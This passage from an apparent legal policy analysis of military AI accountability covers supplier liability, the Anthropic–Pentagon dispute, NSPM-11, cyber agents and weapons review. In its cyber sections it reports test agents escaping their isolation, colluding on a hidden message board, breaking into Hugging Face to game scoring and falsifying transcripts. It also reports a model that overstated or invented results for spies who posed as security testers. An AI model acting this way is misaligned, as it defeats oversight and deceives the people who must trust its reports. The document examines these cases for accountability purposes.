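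Even then, a separate doctrine could block the family's claim. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued both the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that the bar on claims from wartime combat protected the companies too. American courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends, particularly when a contractor ignored the military's instructions. But a company that supplied a drone's software and did what the army asked would have a strong defence against the driver's family.

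Lawyers are also debating who should pay when civilian agents cause harm. In a December article for Just Security, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) found that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of the underlying models. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) likewise wants changes that would make AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

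Rossini's point about developers also applies to military use, where the gap is wider. A model developer may sell to a second company, which builds the model into a targeting program for an army, so the developer never learns what the model did. Civilian law can at least assign responsibility to the business that deployed the agent, but in war the deployer is a state with immunity and secret records. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. That policy offers little to people harmed by American forces, because courts are likely to dismiss their lawsuits.

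A supplier's managers, and in some countries the company itself, can also be liable for complicity in a crime. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two German executives to death for supplying poison gas to concentration camps, knowing how it was being used. In 2007 a Dutch appeals court convicted Frans van Anraat, a businessman who had sold Iraq the ingredients for mustard gas, of complicity in war crimes. The Rome Statute is narrower because it requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

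None of this applies to the maker of the brigade's drones, because the lorry strike was probably not a war crime. Its managers would face more legal risk if they kept supplying a customer after learning that it was using the drones to target civilians. A company is less likely to learn this if it cannot see how its customer uses a model.

Contracts can fill some of these gaps. A supplier can promise a level of accuracy, agree to report faults, forbid certain uses or have the government agree to cover its losses. But a contract binds the parties who sign it, and the driver's family usually cannot enforce it. Restrictions on use protect outsiders only if the supplier is willing and able to insist on them.

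### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic tried to insist on limits to the Pentagon's use of its model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes documents from both sides. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

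In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its AI model Claude. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so the term would have allowed the military to use Claude in them.

Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to the Pentagon, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei said the proposals came from knowledge of how the models fail, not from doubts about the military's expertise, and offered to help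 the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the concerns "understandable", according to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account. But Hegseth said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department, and gave the company until 27 February to accept. If it didn't, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

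The next day, one day before the war against Iran began, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Formal designations of the company as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March.

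The Pentagon set out its case in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that its terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". (The administration calls the department the Department of War.) He complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations, referring to a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, the company said officials would have to call it in real time for an exception to its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

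The strongest reason for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not a supplier, and a commander cannot stop an operation to negotiate over terms of service. This reason does not depend on distrust of Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses. These concerns justify choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but they do not by themselves justify telling the Pentagon's contractors to stop doing business with the company.

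### What the courts have decided

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled largely for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no basis for the designation under the older law, which concerns sabotage by adversaries. The government could still buy AI elsewhere.

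Lin found that after delivery, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model on military systems, or see what users ask. The military's copy has a monitor that scores the risk of each request, but Anthropic never sees the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The limits on use were therefore only contractual. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that the company had secret access.

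On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That case concerned a 2018 law whose wider definition of risk covers manipulation by "any person". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even without a remote switch, the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the military cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

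On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the designation remains in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed several pro-executive rulings since 2018.

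The two courts disagree less about the facts than their results suggest. Anthropic has a lot of influence over a model until delivery and almost none afterwards. The Pentagon limits that influence by testing each new version before approving it, but tests can miss things.

### The supplier clauses of NSPM-11

While the cases were pending, President Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June. The memorandum also ordered the revision of the weapons directive. Two former Pentagon officials quoted in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) trace the memorandum's passages on suppliers to the dispute.

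Section 2(c) directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the clause covers the ability to interfere, a supplier would have to give up a remote switch even if it promised never to use it.

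Section 3(b) of the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The section also covers subcontractors. Agencies may end a contract for default, in which case the company may have to pay for a replacement, or for convenience, in which case the government normally pays for the work already done. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to the president's advisers. Freedberg describes the National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Mythos model as the kind of case for which the memorandum allows an exception.

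It is less clear whether a company breaches this policy merely by writing a restriction into its terms. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads the termination clause as applying to companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, which is probably what the drafters wanted. But the phrase "any lawful use" never appears in the memorandum, and a limit that Anthropic could not enforce technically is hard to call a capability to prevent use. A model trained to refuse some requests comes closer to being one, because the refusal works wherever the model runs.

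The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" only for following its rules against censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for respecting the rights of Americans. This provision does not mention foreign civilians whom an AI system harms. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so the driver's family could not rely on it.

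### Whether responsibility follows control

It seems fair for people to answer for what they can control. On that principle, a government that forbids its supplier to restrict or switch off a model takes over the duties that depend on being able to do so. The table shows how the duties are divided for a supplier in that position.

| Duty | Who can carry it out | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and disclose known weaknesses | Supplier first, then the army | The supplier knows the training and the army knows the mission |
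| Deliver what it promised, with no hidden functions | Supplier | Nobody else controls the design |
| Choose missions and set limits | Army | The supplier may not restrict lawful use |
| Watch for errors and misuse | Army | The supplier cannot see requests or results |
| Stop a model that is failing | Army | The supplier has no switch |
| Warn of faults found later | Supplier | It may learn of them from other customers |
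| Repair the fault | Both | The supplier trains a new version, but the army must report failures and install it |

Suppose another customer tells the supplier of the brigade's recognition software that the software confuses pipes with launch tubes. The supplier cannot recall the software or block its use on roads, but it can warn the army that day. If the army flies the drones anyway, the family will find it much easier to prove that the state failed to take feasible precautions. If the supplier says nothing, it should lose the *Boyle* defence, because it knew of a danger and the government did not.

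A warning can also protect the supplier without protecting the people a weapon endangers. If Anthropic had signed the "any lawful use" term after writing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, its emails would have helped its defence in a later lawsuit. The principle should therefore be limited so that whoever gives up control can be held responsible for that choice. A supplier still decides whether to sell, and if it sells a model it believes is unfit for what it knows the buyer intends, it bears some of the blame for what follows. If the government compels the sale, as Hegseth threatened to do, that share of the blame passes to the government.

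NSPM-11 gives the government nearly all the control over a model once it is in use, but immunity and the bar on combat claims protect it from most liability when the model kills the wrong person. If responsibility followed control, the government, having insisted on that control, would compensate the victim's family even if no one could prove that a soldier or an engineer had been careless.

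## Cyber operations run by AI agents

A cyber agent leaves entries in computer logs, often on machines in several countries. Investigators can trace the parts of a wrecked drone to a factory and sometimes to a unit, but these logs may show what happened without showing who ordered it. The agent can also take thousands of actions before anyone reads about the first. Because soldiers and civilians share networks, it can disable systems that were not named in any order, as the brigade's agent did when it blinded a radar and also cut off a hospital.

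Armed forces keep nearly all of their AI-run cyber operations secret, so the two best-documented cases come from AI companies. In one, a company caught spies using its model. The other began as a company's own test and was not a military operation.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

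Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further, and decided which data to take. If these operators were ever tried, the AI's share of the work would hardly help them, because they had made the decisions that mattered most.

Their reviews were short, however. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in. An agent that takes one action a second takes 3,600 in an hour, so a ten-minute review of that hour allows a sixth of a second per action. The operators therefore had to rely on the agent's own summary, and Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up. An officer who approves a cyber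 operation based on such a summary has no independent information, like a targeting officer who checks a proposal against the database it came from.

Some security researchers doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, the traces that would let other defenders search their networks for the same intruder. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, questioned whether attackers could get models to do so much when the models often refuse or fail ordinary users. Anthropic also corrected an early statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second; the true rate was a few per second.

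The 80 to 90 per cent figure may also leave out work that people did with other tools, because Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of its own model's activity, which was all it could see. The company's records make the general story credible, but its report gives no evidence for blaming China.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately, on computers with no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got around these controls, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The independent evaluator METR examined the agents' records and found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined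 the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The agents apparently carried out the attack to find out how the test was scored. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The agents' written reasoning shows that some had recognised the limits of their task. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then continued towards the goal. Another paused over whether the attack was authorised until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents can draw one another into unintended behaviour. An agent may therefore break a limit that exists only in its instructions, even when it has correctly identified that limit.

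Rickli and Knappe describe today's agents as a technology through which humans act by delegating. That description fits the start of the test better than the end. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. No person had given those assignments. Investigators tracing orders back from the damage would have reached another agent, so they would have had to look instead for the people who started the test and could have stopped it.

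Several people had a chance to intervene. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to connect suspicious activity with the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not yet understand what the message board meant. This resembles the problem of many hands, except that the records show when somebody could have intervened.

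### Who answered for the break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the attack on 16 July, before anyone at the company knew who was behind it. The company had records of more than 17,000 events and could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they used. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after its own monitoring raised an alarm, and publicly admitted its part the next day. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI came forward, which an army at war is unlikely to do.

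OpenAI then published a technical report, notified affected organisations and gave outside investigators access, though it set the limits of their work. METR looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, and its scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing beyond what it notes in the text. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it assessed, so even complete records of an agent's actions need to be checked against records the agent could not alter.

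California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

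California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, neither of which requires proof that anyone meant to attack Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against the practices, the return of money that others lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

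No court has ruled on the allegations. California sued the OpenAI Foundation and its company rather than an engineer or an executive. It avoided the question of which person had a guilty mind by suing the organisation that ran the test. The same approach would rarely work against an army, because states have immunities and claims arising from combat are barred.

The rules for companies also have gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work, which OpenAI used only internally.

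### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

The rules on distinction and proportionality apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Code is not violent in itself, so lawyers look at the effects of a cyber operation. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international legal experts that NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia sponsored, defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Spying alone does not meet this definition, so the campaign that Anthropic reported would not have been an attack even in wartime.

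Lawyers disagree about whether an operation that stops a system from working but breaks nothing counts as an attack. Israel's government counts an operation as an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage. Most of the Tallinn experts would also count a loss of function if restoring it required replacing physical parts. The ICRC counts any operation designed to disable a computer or a network. The table applies these views to three versions of the hospital's outage.

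| View | The network restarts within an hour and no injury is expected | Engineers must reinstall software and no injury is expected | Injury to patients is expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Not an attack | Not an attack | Attack |
| Most Tallinn experts | Not an attack | Not an attack, though some disagreed | Attack |
| ICRC | Attack | Attack | Attack |

Under the narrow view, an army could deliberately disable a city's civilian networks without breaking the rule on distinction, as long as nothing was damaged and nobody was likely to be hurt. That is worse than what the view's defenders worry about, which is that a broad view would discourage armies from switching off a network when the alternative is to bomb it. Under a broad view, the duty to choose the means that spares civilians would still favour switching it off.

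The disagreement may not matter for the brigade. A hospital without its network can lose access to test results, drug records and emergency calls, so an officer who knew about the connection should have expected harm to patients. The test is what was reasonably expected, so failing to ask does not excuse the brigade. Even an operation that is not an attack must respect medical services, and Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations.

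### Foreseeable spread

Proportionality also covers indirect harm if a reasonable attacker would foresee it. The real case closest to the brigade's is Russia's operation against the satellite company Viasat on 24 February 2022, about an hour before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine's military used the service, but the operation also disabled modems across Europe, and a German manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. The malware NotPetya spread further in 2017, from Ukrainian businesses to the shipping company Maersk, an American hospital group and others.

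An attacker can foresee such harm without knowing the victims' names. Suppose 40 organisations use the brigade's regional network, and each has a 3 per cent chance of being a medical service with no adequate backup. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one such service loses its connection is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70 per cent. The brigade would then have to weigh the likely harm to patients against the value of blinding the radar during the drones' flight.

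It is not obvious when anyone could have weighed the harm from disabling the network. The commander ordered the agent to blind a radar, and the agent chose the network afterwards, so the commander could not have weighed that harm when giving the order. Either the staff must assess every route the agent might take, which is rarely possible in an unfamiliar network, or somebody must assess the route once the agent has found it.

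### Attribution

To hold the brigade's state responsible, the hospital would have to link the outage to a machine, the machine to a unit and the unit to a government. The first two links are technical. Investigators compare code, accounts, servers and working habits with those of earlier intrusions, but operations run by agents leave fewer of these clues. The 2025 campaign relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, and agents can run at any hour, so their activity doesn't follow a working day that would suggest a time zone.

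Attackers who use a company's hosted AI model also leave new evidence on the company's service, which is how Anthropic was able to follow the campaign. When an army runs a model on its own systems, as the Pentagon does with Claude, the supplier cannot see the requests and so does not have this evidence.

A state is always legally responsible for what its own soldiers do, but to hold it responsible for hired hackers, the victim must show that the state instructed, directed or controlled them. A United Nations expert group agreed in 2015 that tracing an operation to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

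AI agents make hired hackers more attractive to governments. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally assume the risk that those instructions will be carried out unlawfully. If a ministry hired a contractor to map an enemy's radar network and the contractor's agent disabled a hospital in the process, the ministry could argue that this went beyond its instructions. That argument would fail if the ministry's own soldiers had run the agent.

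Cyberattacks take a long time to attribute even when people carry out most of the operation. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya about eight months after the attack. American prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence officers in October 2020, more than three years after the attack, and Russia has not handed them over.

### What a state owes when others use its territory

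If nobody can prove who sent an agent, the victim can seek redress from the state whose territory it operated from. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The court said that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. Lawyers call this duty due diligence. It requires a state to make reasonable efforts to stop a known harm, but doesn't require those efforts to succeed.

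France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say that the duty binds states in cyberspace. Britain and Israel are not convinced that a specific rule exists. The UN experts' 2015 text says only that states "should" not knowingly allow such use.

The California complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. OpenAI is a private company, so its conduct is not automatically attributable to the United States. But if American authorities knew the intrusions were continuing and did nothing, those governments could complain that the United States had failed to exercise due diligence. That duty might call for measures such as a lawsuit seeking safer testing.

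The speed of an attack limits what due diligence can achieve. According to the California Attorney General, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. A government that learns of such an attack on the fifth day can only help prevent the next one. Due diligence could help prevent the first attack only if it also required governments to regulate risky operations beforehand, and states that accept a duty of due diligence do not agree that it includes such regulation.

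### Who approves cyber agents

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The revision still awaited in late September 2026 could change this. Under the 2023 text, the brigade's drones would need a senior review but its cyber agent would not, even though the agent might endanger more people.

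American cyber operations have their own approval process. A classified 2018 presidential memorandum, NSPM-13, allows the president to delegate authority for time-sensitive operations to the defense secretary. It replaced an Obama-era procedure that required wider agreement among government departments. American law also requires written notice to Congress's defense committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations. This rule mainly covers operations outside publicly acknowledged hostilities, so it probably would not apply to one like the brigade's.

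Britain's National Cyber Force says that its operations must be accountable, precise and calibrated, and that ministers approve them. France places offensive cyber operations under its chief of defence staff. Countries that offer cyber operations to NATO keep control of them, so it is at least clear which government should answer for them. None of these published arrangements sets a rule for operations in which an AI agent chooses the steps.

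Cyber operations run by AI agents are becoming more likely. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that US Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team (a unit that defends networks) made up of agents. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed a strategy emphasising offensive operations and AI.

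Approval by a minister or defense secretary means little if it covers only the goal. The spies in the 2025 campaign required a person's permission before their agent went from examining a system to breaking into it, and again before it entered particularly sensitive systems. The brigade required no permission at either point. A rule that tied each approval to named systems and expected effects would have made the agent stop at the regional network, and an officer would have had to find out who else was using the network.

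## Legal review and approval before fielding

Before a commander can send a drone or a cyber agent on a mission, somebody has to decide that the military may use it. Lawyers check whether troops could use the weapon lawfully, and in some countries senior officials must also approve it. They do this months or years before anyone comes to harm, so they have time to ask how the system fails. Investigators can later question the people who signed off.

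### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A state that buys a drone abroad has the same duty as the state that designed it. The article binds the more than 170 parties to the protocol, including Britain, Russia, China and Ukraine, but not the United States, Israel, India or Turkey. American policy has nevertheless required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974.

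Researchers have identified only around 20 states with a formal review procedure. Others may review weapons without saying so, since Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not require a state to publish its findings or even to disclose that it has carried out a review. No international body checks whether states conduct these reviews.

A reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, and usually asks whether:

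- a treaty bans the weapon, as one bans blinding lasers;
- it causes injury or suffering beyond what its military purpose needs;
- troops can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects;
- it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

The brigade's drones would probably pass legal review. They carry ordinary explosives, and software that mistakes one civilian lorry in 500 for a launcher is far from indiscriminate by nature. Yet in the busy valley, the same software had a 45 per cent chance of making at least one mistaken attack. A weapon can be lawful in general and still be wrong for a particular road. If the reviewer writes only "lawful", the commander doesn't learn where the drones are unsuitable. If the reviewer attaches conditions, such as a ban on searching roads with heavy civilian traffic, the commander can follow them and an inquiry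 can check whether they were met.

### Systems that change after the review

Unlike an artillery shell, an AI agent may behave quite differently in the field from how it did when lawyers reviewed it, because its behaviour depends on the orders it receives, the maps and target images its unit loads, and the version of the model it runs. The reviewer has to decide which of these count as part of the weapon. Reviewing only the aircraft would be nearly worthless if recognition software chooses its targets. The reviewer also has to decide which orders the approval covers. "Attack launchers inside this boundary" may be acceptable when "attack any military vehicle" is not, and an operator can switch from one to the other by typing a few words.

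If a system keeps learning in use, a review covers only the version that the testers saw. The simplest solution is to stop the system from learning before it leaves the test range and to treat each later version as an update.

Reviewing every update afresh would be hopeless for software that changes every fortnight. But the size of an update is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a small adjustment helps the drones find more real launchers, but they now mistake one civilian lorry in 100 instead of one in 500. Among 300 civilian lorries, the chance of at least one mistaken attack rises to 1 − (99/100)^300, or about 95 per cent. It therefore makes more sense to require a new review when an update:

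- adds a type of target, or lets the system work in new surroundings;
- removes a point at which a person approves or can stop an action;
- replaces or retrains the model that recognises targets or plans the mission;
- pushes the error rate outside the range that the reviewer accepted.

New evidence should also prompt another legal review, even if the software has not changed. For example, after the first strike on a lorry carrying pipes, the brigade knows that the agent can mistake such a lorry for a target, which the reviewer did not know.

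Retraining is the awkward item on this list, because a unit may need it urgently to correct a dangerous fault. Armies could borrow a method from American medical regulators, who let the maker of an AI-based device describe in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Changes that stay within the approved plan need no new application. A weapon's plan would need an expiry date, because an enemy trying to fool the software would make the plan go out of date faster than one for a hospital scanner.

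### The American approval procedure

Directive 3000.09 adds a review by senior officials to the ordinary legal review. In the Department of Defense's 2023 text, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The programme determines whether its weapon needs senior review and documents any exemption, before formal development and again before fielding.
2. Before formal development, three people must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
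3. The military service builds and tests the weapon and completes the legal review.
4. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
5. The service monitors the weapon in use. A modified version goes back to step 2 if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it.

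Autonomous weapons need this review by default, including those that also have a semi-autonomous mode. Besides purely semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire at objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against objects;
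- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer does.

The table sets out the main things that the officials must verify at each point.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
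| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the limits users intend, or makes the weapon stop or ask | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
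| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The directive has a separate requirement about civilians only at the design stage. Before fielding, it addresses the risk to them through testing, which must be consistent with the possible consequences of an unintended attack. It sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so the three officials decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

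A working group supports the senior reviewers. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. The group has no vote, but a service can ask it whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems the review is likely to raise. Programme staff who wrongly believe their weapon is exempt may never ask for this advice.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing and legal review, so even an urgently needed weapon should undergo both.

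If the brigade had been American, its drones would have needed approval twice. The approving officials would have asked what the drones would do if they could not finish an attack within the intended time and area. Asking this might not have saved the driver, because the drones were still inside their area at minute 95 and the commander had not shortened the search. Tests could have shown that the drones confused pipes with launch tubes, but only if they had included a lorry carrying pipes.

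Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and accountability problems of these weapons. The process makes particular people answerable for the decision to field a weapon, but outsiders can seldom find out whether those people have made such a decision.

### What is public about completed reviews

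Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the policy, confirmed before the 2023 update that no part of the department had triggered the full review process, as FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports. But in January 2023, officials told campaigners that they could not comment on specific weapons, according to Breaking Defense. That October, they still declined to discuss which weapons had been, were or would be under review (DefenseScoop, 2023).

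A decade without a single review could mean that the United States was not trying to field such weapons, or that programmes avoided the process. Lawfare describes how some leaders in the department mistook the review for a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems, which the 2023 update tried to correct by clarifying the review's scope. A manager who saw the review that way had a good reason to design a weapon that fell just short of requiring one.

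Congress now receives more information than the public does. The Congressional Research Service lists an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, required until the end of 2029, and a duty to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe a newer rule that the committees must receive written notice of a waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, so an urgent exception could become better documented in public than an ordinary approval.

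### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, NSPM-11 gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have been published by 8 December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. The Pentagon may have finished a new version and kept it private, in which case the committees should have received notice.

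The memorandum sets competing aims for the revision. The White House told agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standard testing methods for AI within 120 days, to be published only "where appropriate". Hegseth had already favoured speed, writing in a January strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

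A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or AI targeting recommendations?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights in allied countries?
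3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against enemy manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm?
4. What protects civilians in host nations?
5. Have allies received briefings about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often?
6. Who is working on civilian harm from these systems, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys them, have its own staff for this?

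Neither Gallego nor the Pentagon appears to have published a reply. The letter is mostly about American troops and their hosts, and only its last question might cover a lorry driver behind enemy lines.

### The provisions in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried in June to put much of the directive into law. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive alone, but only Congress can change a statute. The committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the existing review process into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang reports that it would also:

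- require fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control;
- set criteria for testing, and make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that systems work against an adapting enemy;
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- ban the use of AI or autonomy to decide on launching or detonating a nuclear weapon.

The text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It also draws on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Kelly's bill was meant to keep human authority over lethal force.

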